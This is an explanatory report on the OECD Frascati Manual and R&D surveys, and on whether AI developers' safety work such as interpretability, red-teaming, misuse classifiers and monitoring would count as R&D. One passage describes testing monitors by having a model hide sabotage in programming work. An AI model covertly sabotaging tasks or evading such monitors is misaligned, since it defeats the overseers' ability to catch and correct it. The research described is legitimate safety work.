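# The Frascati Manual and business R&amp;D surveys as a model for measuring AI safety research

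## What the Frascati Manual is and why AI safety spending is hard to know

The Frascati Manual is the international standard for defining and measuring research and experimental development (R&D), which means creative and systematic work to increase knowledge or to devise new applications of it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, issued the first edition in 1963 and the current one in 2015. National statistical offices follow the Manual when they survey companies about R&D. Each company answers in confidence, and the office publishes totals.

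AI safety research is research meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm. AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, do a large share of it. Where that work counts as R&D, the national totals already include its cost, but they combine it with everything else those companies spend on research, so nobody can tell from the totals how much went to safety.

### What an official R&D statistic is

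An official R&D statistic is a government estimate of how much a country, or one part of its economy, spent on R&D in a given year. Related figures count the people who did the work. The statistic differs from the research budget in a company's annual report mainly because the statistical office sets the definition of R&D and every company in the survey reports against it. The office publishes totals across many companies, so readers cannot see any single company's answer.

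The US government has surveyed companies about R&D every year since 1953, a decade before the Manual existed. The survey has been called the Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey since 2019. The Census Bureau and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation, sponsor it jointly, and the Census Bureau collects the answers. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* puts company spending on R&D in the United States at $722 billion for 2023, up 4.4% from the year before. Companies paid for $635 billion of this themselves. Most of the remaining $86 billion came from the federal government, other US companies and foreign companies. Basic research, which has no immediate commercial use in view, made up 6% of the spending, and development, the work of making or improving products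 and processes, made up 79%.

Businesses perform most American R&D. The national total, which also includes universities, government laboratories and non-profit organisations, was $937 billion in 2023, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. The same series starts in 1953 at about $5 billion, not adjusted for inflation.

*Useful Stats*, from SSTI, a US non-profit organisation that follows regional innovation policy, puts business R&D for 2024 at $765 billion and describes this as a rise of 6.9%. However, $765 billion is 6.0% above the 2023 figure of $722 billion, and a 6.9% rise would need a 2023 total nearer $716 billion. NCSES may have revised the 2023 figure downwards, which would be routine. The U.S. Census Bureau discontinued BERD after the 2024 round and moved its questions into the Annual Business Survey, a broader questionnaire for employers, according to its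 *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)* page. The Bureau's *Annual Business Survey (ABS) Program* gives the reasons as better data, less work for respondents and more efficient operation. The Bureau scheduled the combined form to be mailed in May 2026.

These totals depend on thousands of companies each interpreting a definition and applying it to their own books. In the 2023 round, some companies reread the definition and removed spending that did not qualify. NCSES found that this lowered the national total by a meaningful amount and made comparisons with earlier years unreliable.

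Survey results are used to track R&D spending by industry, study what drives productivity and frame science and tax policy, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). Central banks also study corporate R&D. The St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) finds that software and biotechnology dominate American companies' research spending and that AI-related spending is surging. R&D also counts toward gross domestic product. Since a 2008 revision of the international rules for national accounts, statisticians have treated R&D as investment, like a new factory, based on the Manual's definitions.

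The published breakdowns are fairly coarse. NCSES sorts the $722 billion by type of R&D, industry, source of funds, company size and state. California accounts for 34.4% of the total, and software publishers spend the equivalent of 14.6% of their sales on R&D. None of these categories isolates AI research, let alone AI safety research. Business Quarter's *UK business R&D spending reaches £57bn* (2026) gives a separate figure for software, £11.5 billion of the £57 billion in UK business R&D in 2025. If that figure includes AI developers' safety work at all, it combines it with R&D on other software, such as payroll systems and video games.

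### How the Manual became a world standard

When countries define R&D differently, their figures are hard to compare, because one may include market research or routine testing that another leaves out. In June 1963 the OECD met national experts on R&D statistics at the Villa Falconieri in Frascati, a town outside Rome, to agree on a common practice. The resulting document, *Proposed Standard Practice for Surveys of Research and Development*, soon became known as the Frascati Manual.

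The current edition, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), is the seventh. A standing group, the Working Party of National Experts on Science and Technology Indicators (NESTI), is responsible for the text. Its members come largely from the statistical offices, ministries and research councils that produce or use the figures. John Jankowski, one of the two lead editors of the 2015 edition, worked at the US National Science Foundation, which is responsible for the American survey. The rules are therefore written largely by people who have had to apply them, and the Manual draws heavily on the successes and failures of earlier surveys. NESTI has also produced related manuals, including the Oslo Manual on measuring innovation.

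The Manual's general part gives five criteria for what counts as R&D and explains how to measure the money and staff devoted to it. Separate chapters cover companies, governments, universities and non-profit organisations, because a university's accounts are very different from a manufacturer's. The 2015 revision was among the most substantial so far. Its editors gave particular attention to cross-border research and to the growing variety of arrangements in which one organisation pays for R&D and another performs it. The Manual is still only guidance, and any legal duty to answer a survey comes from national law.

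The Manual is used well beyond the OECD's membership, partly through the efforts of UNESCO and the European Union. China is the largest example. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026), the country's annual communiqué on science and technology spending, defines R&D in almost the same words as the Manual and also divides it into basic research, applied research and experimental development. The shared definition allows some comparisons that would otherwise be guesswork. Experimental development accounted for 81.5% of Chinese R&D spending in 2025 and 67% of American spending in 2023. Basic research accounted for 7.2% in China and 15% in the United States.

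Even with common definitions, sources can disagree about which country spends the most on R&D. *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the national total as 3.93 trillion yuan (about $584.5 billion) and quotes an official who ranks China second in the world. NCSES, working from OECD data adjusted for international comparability, estimates that China overtook the United States in 2024. These rankings can both be right, because the Chinese total is far below the American one at market exchange rates, but the order can reverse after adjusting for price differences between the countries.

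In the foreword to the Manual, the OECD treats R&D as an input to innovation and declines to advise on whether governments should set spending targets. An R&D total measures effort, and a country can spend a great deal on research that leads nowhere. The same caution would apply to any figure for AI safety spending.

### What AI safety research is, and who wants to know how much there is

An AI model's behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of data. Developers do not write it line by line, so even they cannot list in advance everything the model will do. Much safety research starts from this problem.

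Some AI safety research, known as interpretability, tries to work out what the numbers in a trained model represent. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found a pattern of activity inside one of them that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they artificially strengthened the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. Researchers hope to use similar methods to find and adjust more consequential patterns, such as those involved in deception.

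Other researchers test what a model can do without studying its internals. Before a release, a team may check whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, or could break into a computer network without human help. Such tests are hard to design because a model may fail only for lack of the right prompt or tools, leading testers to underestimate it.

A third line of work concerns how to train a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, including on tasks too long or too technical for a person to check. Some teams assume that training will sometimes fail, so they build monitors that watch an AI system while it works and stop it when it does something forbidden. To test a monitor, researchers can instruct a model to hide sabotage in an ordinary programming task, then count how often the monitor catches it.

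These examples are easy to recognise as safety research, but plenty of other work is harder to classify. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell, and people in the field disagree about what counts as safety research.

Governments have reason to want a figure for AI safety spending. Without some idea of what companies are already doing, a ministry deciding how much public money to put into AI safety may fund work that already exists and miss work that does not. The need becomes more pressing as research shifts into companies, because less of it is then open to inspection, as public budgets are. *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (Gibson, 2026) reported OECD data showing that government R&D budgets across member countries fell by 2.7% in real terms in 2025, the second annual fall in a row, while spending by the largest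 corporate investors rose faster than before.

Researchers who study the field want to know which problems attract staff and computing power. The public has an interest in knowing whether developers take the risks of their products as seriously as they say they do, and spending is one of the few signs of this that an outsider could in principle check.

A figure for AI safety spending could show a government changes worth investigating, such as spending halving in a year under an unchanged definition. There are still good reasons not to give the figure too much weight. A cheap experiment can matter more than an expensive one, and a company that expects the public to judge it by its safety budget has a strong incentive to relabel ordinary engineering as safety. These objections apply more to ranking companies by spending than to measuring it at all.

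### What developers disclose

Company accounts are not designed to show how much a company spends on AI safety research. US and international accounting rules require a company to disclose the total R&D cost that it charged to expense each year, but not to split that total by purpose. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, reported $49.3 billion of R&D expense for 2024, a single figure that covers web search, phones, self-driving cars and the AI models of Google DeepMind.

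A privately held American company generally doesn't have to publish its accounts. When it applies to sell shares to the public, it must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that includes audited accounts. The same rule still applies to the R&D line, so the filing doesn't have to include a figure for safety. A developer can volunteer one, there or elsewhere, but it would be choosing its own boundary between safety and other research, and an auditor would have no accepted standard to check that boundary against.

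Developers also publish system cards, which accompany a new model and describe the tests they ran on it and the results. These can be very informative about a model's behaviour, but they aren't meant to report what the tests cost or how many people worked on them. Outsiders can try to estimate the effort by counting published papers, though this misses any work a company doesn't publish.

Outsiders may learn little about safety spending from a figure that a company volunteers. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. It did not publish how much computing power that was, so nobody outside the company could convert the share into dollars or check whether the team received it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. That month, *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received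 anything near the promised amount.

Even a complete and honest set of accounts would leave the question wide open. Take an invented developer with $4 billion of R&D expense. Its dedicated safety teams cost $100 million. It spends another $150 million on computing power for testing models before release, and $350 million on training them to refuse harmful requests. Count only the teams and safety is 2.5% of R&D; count all three items and it is 15%. The published accounts are identical in both cases. (All of these figures are invented.)

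A statistical office, unlike a reader of company accounts, can impose one definition on every company and promise confidentiality. US law protects companies' answers to the BERD Survey, and companies report details there that they leave out of their annual reports. But the survey's designers had a very different population in mind. The 2023 sample represented 1,157,000 companies, and the published categories are broad enough for most of them to recognise. There are few advanced AI developers, and they and their critics disagree about what counts as AI safety research, so it is unclear whether a confidential R&D survey can measure it.

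## How the Frascati Manual decides what counts as R&D

An R&D survey can count a company's safety research only if it meets the survey's definition of R&D. The OECD's Frascati Manual defines R&D as creative, systematic work that people do to add to the "stock of knowledge" and to find new uses for what is already known. This stock includes knowledge of people, culture and society, so a study in economics or history can qualify, just as one in chemistry can.

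The definition of R&D has barely changed between editions. *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation of official texts, gives the 2002 wording as "creative work undertaken on a systematic basis", while the current edition says "creative and systematic work". The main change in 2015 was a list of five criteria that the work must meet. Earlier editions only implied these criteria, as the OECD explains in *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), and national statistical offices filled the gap with their own guidance.

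The criteria apply to projects, which the Manual defines as sets of activities that an organisation manages for a specific purpose, each with its own objectives and expected outcomes. A project counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

### The five criteria

A project is novel if it aims at new findings. In a university, this normally means an advance on what anyone in the field already knows. In a company, the findings must be new to the business and not already in use in the industry. Reverse engineering a rival's product isn't R&D, however much the firm learns, because the knowledge already existed. An attempt to reproduce an earlier result can qualify if it turns up discrepancies.

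R&D requires new knowledge, and a new product is neither necessary nor sufficient. In one of the OECD's examples, adding lessons that mechanics have learned from ordinary maintenance to a passenger aircraft's maintenance manual can be R&D, if someone codifies those lessons as part of an R&D project. Novelty is hard to judge because a company can't see everything its rivals know. For software, the OECD offers a more practical test, which rules out work on advances that were publicly available before the project began.

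To count as creative, a project must have original ideas that improve on existing knowledge, so routine changes to a product don't qualify. Developing a new way to do a routine task still can. For example, processing data and training staff are not R&D, but developing new methods for either may be. The OECD also treats a human contribution as essential, so every R&D project needs a researcher.

A project is uncertain if nobody can specify at the outset exactly what it will produce or what it will cost. The team may not know whether the goal is achievable at all, or may be confident of reaching the goal but unsure how much time and money it will take. Either is enough, so this criterion is easier to meet than it may sound. The uncertainty must be scientific or technical. In its later guidance on software, the OECD rules out uncertainty about whether customers will want the product.

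Systematic work is planned and budgeted, and the organisation keeps records of both the process and the outcome. It should be possible to identify the project's purpose and who paid for it. A company can meet this criterion without a laboratory or a research department. Even a very small team working on a practical problem qualifies if it includes a researcher. In *What is Science?* (2007), the historian Benoît Godin argued that statisticians had taken "systematic" to mean research conducted on a regular basis, which mostly happens in large laboratories, and that surveys had therefore covered small firms badly. The 2015 edition of the manual partly addresses this complaint by explicitly covering occasional R&D and small-scale projects, but a small firm that keeps no project records would still struggle to show that it had done any R&D.

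Finally, other researchers must be able to use or reproduce the results. Universities usually meet this criterion by publishing. A company can meet it while keeping its results secret, as long as it records the results and how it reached them for other researchers in the business. Knowledge that stays in one engineer's head does not qualify, since the company could lose it when the engineer leaves. Failed projects qualify because a record showing that a hypothesis was wrong, or that a product is not feasible as planned, is a result others can use.

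Many activities meet some of these criteria but not others. Industrial design is often original, a dedicated team usually does it, and it produces documents that other people can work from. But most design fails the uncertainty criterion, because skilled designers can generally be confident of delivering what the client asked for. The OECD contrasts a standard building, whose outcome is in little doubt, with a more ambitious one that may need R&D alongside the usual design tools. Artistic performance is creative, but it fails the novelty and transferability criteria, because performers look for new expression rather than new knowledge, and nobody can transfer whatever knowledge results.

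Statisticians can treat most projects at a research institute or research university as R&D because of where the work takes place, without testing each one against all five criteria. Projects at companies have to pass all five.

### A worked case: blood tests

The Frascati Manual counts a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug as R&D, but not a routine blood test at a medical check-up. Both examples date from the first edition, the OECD's *Proposed Standard Practice for Surveys of Research and Development* (1963). The comparison is useful because the physical procedure can be identical in both cases.

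The check-up is not novel, because it adds to what the doctor knows about the patient but not to medical knowledge. It doesn't call for an original idea either. The uncertainty criterion is about whether the work will achieve its aim and with what resources. A laboratory that runs the same test every day knows both, even though it doesn't know the patient's result in advance. The check-up does meet the other two criteria, because the laboratory plans, budgets for and records its tests, and another laboratory could repeat them. But meeting two of the five criteria is not enough for the check-up to count as R&D.

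Now suppose that researchers suspect that a new drug reduces the number of platelets, which help blood to clot. Nobody yet knows whether it does, so the finding would be new. Turning the suspicion into a hypothesis and designing a study that could prove it wrong takes creativity. The drug may not have this effect, or the study may need far more patients than the researchers expected. They work to a protocol and a budget, and they write up the results, even if their suspicion was mistaken, so that others can check them.

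The programme therefore meets all five criteria, and the cost of each blood test within it counts as R&D, although none of the tests would count on its own. Tests that count look the same in the laboratory as tests that don't, so a statistician has to know which project each test belongs to and what the project is for.

### Basic research, applied research and experimental development

The OECD divides R&D into three types, mainly by the expected use of the results. Basic research is done to gain new knowledge about the foundations of phenomena and observable facts, with no particular application in view. Applied research is also done to gain new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and produces more of it, to make new products or processes or improve existing ones.

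In plastics, for example, a chemist who studies how a class of polymer-forming reactions behaves under different conditions is doing basic research. Trying to optimise one of these reactions to yield a polymer with particular physical properties is applied research. Experimental development consists of scaling up the laboratory process and evaluating ways to manufacture the polymer and products made from it.

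The OECD's examples from computing are less clear-cut. It classes research on the general properties of algorithms for handling large amounts of real-time data as basic, and research to reduce spam by studying how spammers operate as applied. Its example of experimental development is a start-up that takes code written by researchers and develops the business case for a marketing product based on it. Developing a business case sounds more like commercial planning than an experiment, and the OECD excludes market research from R&D in the same chapter.

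It helps to classify a project by asking how soon its results are likely to be used and how many different fields could use them. The answers won't always point to a single type. One team may do all three types of work, and some projects, such as the search for a treatment for an epidemic disease, fall into more than one. The OECD uses the term "oriented basic research" for basic research that researchers expect to help with a recognised problem, such as saving energy, without having a specific use in mind. The types don't form a fixed sequence, because researchers may return to basic questions when they run into a problem in development.

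Moving a project from one type of R&D to another leaves total R&D unchanged. The boundary between experimental development and work that isn't R&D matters much more, because development makes up most business R&D. Companies also call a great deal of work outside that boundary "development".

Product development runs from the first idea to the market launch. Experimental development is one possible stage of it, in which engineers test general knowledge for a specific application, and it ends when the five criteria no longer apply. For example, a carmaker might test whether an existing technology would work in a model it is designing. This can be R&D because the tests may fail and the engineers have to adapt the technology to a new use. Planning the production line and advertising the car are part of product development, but not of experimental development. Some companies develop new products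 without doing any R&D.

The OECD also excludes pre-production development, which is non-experimental work on a product or system before it goes into production. The term comes from defence and aerospace. Once a fighter-bomber has reached flight testing, its makers may need up to ten more airframes to integrate it into a wider air defence system. This means combining components that nobody has combined in this way before. Much of that work is experimental development, though some of it lacks the necessary novelty. When the integrated system works, the makers may build a small batch for operational trials. This later work is not R&D, but any new experimental development needed to solve problems found in the trials is.

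The 2002 edition covered pre-production development in an annex, and the 2015 edition moved it into the main text on definitions. The US government then told its agencies to leave such work out of the R&D they reported. NCSES's *Statistical Definition of Development Clarified* (2021) reports that federal R&D budget authority, the amount agencies are legally allowed to commit, was $125.3 billion for the 2017 fiscal year, when it would have been $155.0 billion under the earlier instructions. The total fell by nearly a fifth without any change in research policy. Most of the excluded money was Department of Defense spending on upgrades to systems that were already in service or approved for full production.

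### Prototypes, routine tests and other borderline cases

The 1963 edition borrowed a test from the US National Science Foundation to classify work on the boundary between R&D and ordinary business. Work counts as R&D if its main objective is still to improve the product or process. It does not count if the product is more or less settled and the company is mainly trying to develop a market or get production running smoothly. The current edition's rules for particular activities follow much the same logic.

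| Activity | R&D? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Yes | While the main objective is further improvement |
| Pilot plants | Yes | While the main purpose is R&D |
| Industrial design | Partly | Design needed during R&D counts; design for the production process does not |
| Industrial engineering and tooling up | Partly | "Feedback" R&D and tooling up in innovation processes count; work for production processes does not |
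| Trial production | Partly | Counts if it involves full-scale testing followed by more design and engineering |
| Pre-production development | No | |
| After-sales service and trouble-shooting | No | Except "feedback" R&D |
| Patent and licence work | No | Except patent work directly connected with R&D projects |
| Routine tests | No | Even when R&D staff do them |
| Data collection | No | Except as an integral part of R&D |
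| Routine compliance with inspections, standards and regulations | No | |

A company developing a pump for corrosive liquids may need several prototypes so that it can run each one with a different chemical until it wears out. If a prototype fails, the engineers use what they have learned to improve the design. All of this counts as R&D until the engineers have made the necessary changes and the pump has passed its tests. Further copies of a successful prototype don't count, even if the research staff build them to meet an urgent need, and neither do the first units off a production line, whatever the company calls them.

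Some prototypes are also used commercially. The first of a new line of nuclear power stations, for example, may use almost entirely existing technology, and it will generate electricity for customers as well as data for engineers. The OECD counts only the additional costs that arise because the station is experimental. But a pilot plant can sell its output and still count in full as R&D, as long as its primary purpose is not commercial.

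R&D can also resume after a new product moves to a production unit, because technical problems usually remain and some of them need more research. The OECD calls this "feedback" R&D and includes it. Most trouble-shooting doesn't qualify, because it involves finding a fault and making a minor change to standard equipment. A label such as "customer support" is therefore a poor guide to whether work is R&D. If two engineers on the same support team were handling customer complaints, and only one complaint required new knowledge to resolve, only the engineer working on that complaint would be doing R&D.

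Testing follows a similar rule. Checking products against a standard and benchmarking by established methods are not R&D, but any time the same staff spend devising new or substantially better ways of testing counts. The cost of collecting data counts when researchers collect it specially for a study. Unemployment figures that a government gathers every quarter are excluded, even if researchers later use them.

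Companies test new drugs on human volunteers in four phases, the first three before the authorities allow production. By convention, statisticians can treat phases 1 to 3 as R&D so that countries' figures are comparable. Phase 4, which continues testing after approval, counts only if it leads to a further scientific or technological advance. Not everything a company does before approval counts as R&D, because there can be a long wait after phase 3 during which it may begin marketing the drug or developing its manufacturing process.

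With this convention, companies don't have to argue over whether each trial counts as R&D. It also shows that legally required testing can count as R&D rather than routine compliance. Companies must complete the first three phases before they can sell a drug, and these phases still count, presumably because nobody can be sure beforehand how a new drug will affect patients. The rule is easy to apply because the pharmaceutical industry already divides its trials into standard phases, with a regulator's decision between the third and the fourth. An industry without such phases would have to use the five criteria.

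### Software

Software is harder to classify, partly because much of it is a routine part of projects that contain no research. The OECD counts a software project as R&D only if its completion depends on a scientific or technological advance and the project aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty systematically. The advance can be small, and the OECD expects most advances in software to be incremental. An upgrade to an existing program may qualify if it adds to the stock of knowledge. Using a program for a new purpose is not an advance in itself.

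Developing a new operating system or programming language counts as R&D, as does building a search engine on original technologies or using new techniques to make an algorithm more efficient. Resolving conflicts within hardware or software by re-engineering a whole system or network may also count. Building a business application with known methods and existing tools is not R&D, nor is making a website with existing tools, adding a user function to an existing application, or solving a technical problem that earlier projects have solved on the same kind of system.

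Several software activities count as R&D only under certain conditions. Creating an original encryption technique is R&D, but applying a standard one or running standard checks on security or data integrity is not. Adapting a product for one customer doesn't count unless the work produces knowledge that significantly improves the underlying program. Routine debugging counts only if it takes place before experimental development ends.

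A software project can also contain unplanned R&D. Engineers may set out to build a commercial product entirely from available technologies, then discover that they need research to make the parts work together. Several projects that would not qualify separately may also create technological uncertainty when a company combines them. Some software that is not novel, such as a simple program that records the progress of an experiment, counts because it is part of a larger R&D project.

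These rules take up only a few paragraphs of the Manual. The OECD has since acknowledged that it should arguably have given software more space, and its 2025 guidance also covers machine learning.

### Why the definition has lasted, and where it depends on judgement

The 1963 edition defined fundamental research, applied research and development separately, and distinguished research from other work by "an element of novelty or innovation". The current criteria still reflect that idea. *Frascati Manual and Evolution in the Collection of Data* (Kuusisto and Flowers, 2024) reviewed all seven editions and found that the OECD had refined the core definitions without changing their meaning. Over those editions, the manual grew from 60 pages to 402.

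Member countries negotiate the text, and they have a strong reason to keep the definition unchanged, because a change that captures more of modern research also makes new figures harder to compare with past ones. The Soviet Union's science statistics were broader and included activities such as scientific information and standardisation, and UNESCO developed a broader concept that included education. Godin finds that such proposals had little success, and attributes the survival of the narrower definition to "history, ideology, politics and … statistics". The OECD's definition has become even harder to replace since national accountants began to rely on it in 2008.

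The first edition also argued, more practically, that any economic statistic needs a boundary and that some activities could always plausibly fall on either side of it. According to the OECD, the exact position matters little if the boundary is clear and the disputed amounts are relatively small. What matters most is that countries agree on it. This is a reasonable argument for international comparisons, but the American defence figures suggest that the disputed amounts are not always small, since a clarification can remove almost a fifth of federal R&D.

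More broadly, Kuusisto and Flowers suggest that the revisions may amount to a series of "fixes" to an ageing system that was designed for manufacturers with separate research departments and is ill-suited to software and services. They base this on a reading of the successive editions, which cannot show how far the resulting figures are wrong. But the OECD concedes that service companies often organise R&D less formally than manufacturers do and sometimes fail to recognise it as R&D.

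Perhaps the most serious objection is that the cut-off rests on judgement. The OECD admits that it is difficult to define precisely where experimental development ends and pre-production development begins, and leaves it to "engineering judgement" to decide when the novelty ends and the work becomes routine. In 1963 it had already accepted that no definition could cover every circumstance, and described its conventions for separating research from related work as "to some extent arbitrary". Examples and good records can reduce disagreement, and a convention like the one for drug trials can remove much of it, but none of these helps much when competent people disagree about whether the same work is still experimental.

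The US Department of Defense, for example, had reported its system upgrades as R&D for years, and it paid private companies to do most of the work. When NCSES and the Census Bureau interviewed defence contractors, they found considerable evidence that the companies did not regard a substantial share of that work as R&D.

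## Which safety work at AI developers counts as R&D

Most safety work at an AI developer involves writing, training or testing software, so whether it counts as R&D depends mainly on the OECD's rules for software. In February 2025 the OECD released draft guidance on software and machine learning (training software on data, as developers do to make AI models). It presented the draft as a future annex to the Manual and has since published the guidance as a technical paper that complements the 2015 edition. The rules described below come from the draft.

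The OECD guidance does not change the definition of R&D or its five criteria. It is mainly for statisticians, who can use it to train colleagues and answer companies' questions. Nearly 43% of US business R&D spending in 2021 went to software products or software embedded in other products, so small differences in which software work companies count as R&D can greatly change the national total.

Part of the difficulty is that programmers use "development" for almost anything they do to a program, whereas experimental development has to test a technical hypothesis whose outcome nobody knows in advance. Software teams can also repair a faulty program and run it again within minutes, so they may experiment, fix faults and adapt the product for customers all in the same week. Amazon declines to report R&D separately in its public accounts. It told the US financial regulator that it researches,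 designs, develops and maintains products simultaneously, and that any dividing line would be imprecise. The OECD cautions that this may not reflect how companies answer confidential surveys, but it suspects that more companies are becoming reluctant to separate R&D from other technical work.

### Software inside a larger project

A lot of the code that safety researchers write is ordinary. They need programs to run experiments, store the results and draw graphs, and few of these programs would meet the five criteria on their own. The OECD recommends three steps for deciding how much of this software to count:

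1. Decide whether the whole project is R&D. If it is, the software doesn't have to be novel or creative in itself.
2. Ask whether the project would be viable without the software. If it would, the software doesn't count.
3. Ask whether the software is only for this project. If it has other uses, the company should count only part of the cost, and it should be especially wary of counting software that earns revenue on its own.

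Suppose that an interpretability team builds a tool to record a model's internal activity. The research is R&D and can't go ahead without the recordings, so the tool passes the first two steps. But the company also uses the tool to watch over its commercial products. If the tool cost $2 million and the research accounts for 60% of its use, the company might report $1.2 million as R&D. (These figures are invented.)

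Exclusive use is probably the hardest condition for an AI developer to meet, because its safety researchers likely share much of their software with the teams that build and run its products. The OECD asks companies to split such costs but doesn't prescribe a formula.

### The stages of a machine learning project

When software is the goal of a project, as with an AI model, the project itself must meet the five criteria, and it may do so for only part of its life. The OECD considers six stages, taken from an industry standard for machine learning projects.

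Planning counts as R&D to the extent that it deals with technical questions, such as whether machine learning could solve the problem and whether enough data exists to train a model. Work on legal constraints does not count. However, the OECD accepts that a company may need to do R&D to anticipate how an application will affect society, so some research into how people might misuse a planned model could count.

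Data preparation (collecting, cleaning and labelling data) counts as R&D only if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. If a team collects thousands of harmful requests to study how models refuse them, the cost of collecting them counts. If the company also uses the requests to update a filter in one of its products, it should leave out a share of the cost.

In the model engineering stage, a team chooses the model's design, trains it and measures its performance. The OECD regards most of this work as experimental development at best, though people in the industry may call it research, because practitioners usually apply existing model libraries to their own data. It makes an exception for a separate project devoted solely to studying the features of models. The OECD's description of usual practice fits a bank training a fraud detector better than it fits a company training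 one of the world's most advanced models, because that company may have no existing method to copy.

In the evaluation stage, the team finds out whether the model is ready for use by testing it on new data, asking subject experts to look for errors, and checking that it complies with industrial, ethical and legal requirements. The OECD sees some similarity to phase 3 drug trials, which statisticians count as R&D by convention, but it does not extend the convention to AI. Whether an evaluation counts as R&D depends on whether the project's R&D needs it and on the kind of uncertainty it resolves.

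By default, work after deployment does not count as R&D. The OECD compares deployment to phase 4 drug trials, which count only if they bring a further advance. It is most sceptical about monitoring and maintenance, which normally count only if the team has to start the whole cycle again. Developing a new AI system to do the monitoring is a separate project that can qualify, even though operating the system afterwards does not.

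### When a safety test is research

Much safety work consists of testing, and the comparison with drug trials doesn't settle which tests count. A more practical rule comes from *CIRD81960*, a page of the internal manual that officials at HMRC, the UK tax authority, use to decide which software projects qualify for R&D tax relief. Testing counts if its purpose is to feed back into development, but not if the team has already resolved the technical uncertainties and only wants to confirm that the software works.

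Early tests of small pieces of code are likely to count, because the results help engineers solve the technical problem. Tests of how a system's parts work together can count when nobody knows whether the combination will work. HMRC notes that some security testing is merely confirmatory, but accepts tests that help resolve a technical uncertainty. It normally excludes tests of whether users like the look of a product. The rule concerns a test's purpose, so a test designed to guide development should still count if it finds nothing wrong.

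Statisticians don't have to follow tax rules, but the OECD recommends that they learn from them, partly because tax rules influence the records companies keep. A company that has already sorted its tests into R&D and non-R&D for a tax claim may well reuse that split when it answers a survey.

HMRC's rule and the comparison with drug trials can lead to different conclusions about whether safety work is R&D. By phase 3, a drug company has usually settled on a drug and is testing whether it is safe and effective enough to sell. The trial counts as R&D even though it may not lead to any change in the drug. An AI developer might check whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, using the same questions and scoring every time. Nobody knows in advance how a new model will score, so the check resembles a drug trial. But the developer already knows how to run the test and roughly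 what it will cost, learns about one model rather than models in general, and may change nothing if the score is low.

Repeating an established safety test is probably closer to a routine blood test than to a drug trial, because the test will almost certainly produce a score. The OECD also excludes from R&D the pre-production units that a company builds to obtain a technical or legal certificate, even though the company can't be sure of getting one. A statistical office could still decide to count all safety tests before a model's release, as it does the first three phases of drug trials. For a developer that releases models often, that could greatly change reported R&D.

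### Eight kinds of safety work

Neither the OECD's draft nor HMRC's page gives examples from AI safety, so this report applied their rules itself to reach the verdicts in the table. These verdicts are unofficial and illustrative, and a statistical office might disagree with some of them.

| Safety work | R&D? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Yes | It seeks new knowledge of how models work, and nobody can specify the findings in advance |
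| New alignment training methods | Yes | The team doesn't know whether a method will make a model behave as intended, or what it will take |
| Building a new dangerous-capability test | Yes | Devising a new or substantially better way of testing counts |
| Rerunning that test on each release | Usually no | The method is established; a rerun counts if its purpose is to guide further development |
| Red-teaming | Partly | Looking for unknown weaknesses in order to fix them can count; confirming that known attacks fail does not |
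| Misuse classifiers | Partly | Developing a new detection technique counts; running a classifier or updating it by a known method does not |
| Live monitoring and incident response | Mostly no | This is operation and maintenance, unless an incident raises a problem that needs new research |
| Legal compliance | No | Routine compliance is excluded, though a legal duty can lead to research that counts separately |

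A team's name doesn't determine whether its work counts as R&D. A research unit may also do testing, quality control and analysis, which the OECD includes only if the unit does them primarily in the interests of R&D. A developer therefore shouldn't report its safety department's whole budget as R&D, and it should include research by product teams without "safety" in their names.

Interpretability is perhaps the clearest case of R&D. HMRC accepts current research papers on a technical problem as a sign that the problem is uncertain, and researchers regularly publish papers on how to understand the inside of a model. Interpretability may also be one of the few safety activities that count as research rather than experimental development, because the OECD makes an exception for projects that only study the features of models. But a developer that runs a finished interpretability tool on every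 new model before release is doing routine testing rather than R&D.

Developing a new method of alignment training, which aims to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend, counts as R&D until the team has resolved the technical uncertainty. Using the same method on the next model is then ordinary production, even if the training run costs far more than all the experiments did. Copying another developer's published method isn't R&D either, though adapting it can be. HMRC even accepts combining standard technologies as R&D if a competent professional couldn't readily work out how to make them function together.

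In red-teaming, people attack a model to find ways to make it misbehave. A red-teamer who discovers a new type of attack and records how it works, so that colleagues can build a defence, is contributing to research. One who tries known attacks before release is checking that existing defences work. The same person may do both in one afternoon, so the company would need fairly detailed records to separate the two.

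Red-teaming is even harder to classify when outside contractors do it. If a contractor's work is R&D in its own right, the OECD attributes the R&D to the contractor. If the work is not R&D by itself but is necessary for the developer's research project, the developer counts the fee in its own R&D spending and the contractor reports no R&D.

A misuse classifier is a program that screens requests or answers for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to build a weapon. Early versions may require experiments, because the team has to find out whether a program can tell a dangerous chemistry question from a student's homework. Retraining an existing classifier every month on the latest examples is closer to maintenance than to R&D.

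Monitoring a deployed model for misuse isn't R&D, and neither is blocking an offending account. Both are like keeping daily temperature records, which the Frascati Manual doesn't count as R&D, although it does count investigating new methods of measuring temperature. If an incident exposes a failure that nobody understands, investigating and fixing it can count. HMRC also allows R&D to restart when a new technical problem emerges during maintenance.

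The Manual excludes routine compliance and legal advice from R&D, but work that a law requires can still count, as drug trials do. If a law required AI developers to assess a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, devising the measurement could be R&D. The OECD also suggests that some ethics and compliance staff may count as a project's supporting personnel if their work is essential to the R&D.

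### Why reported research could fall as protection improves

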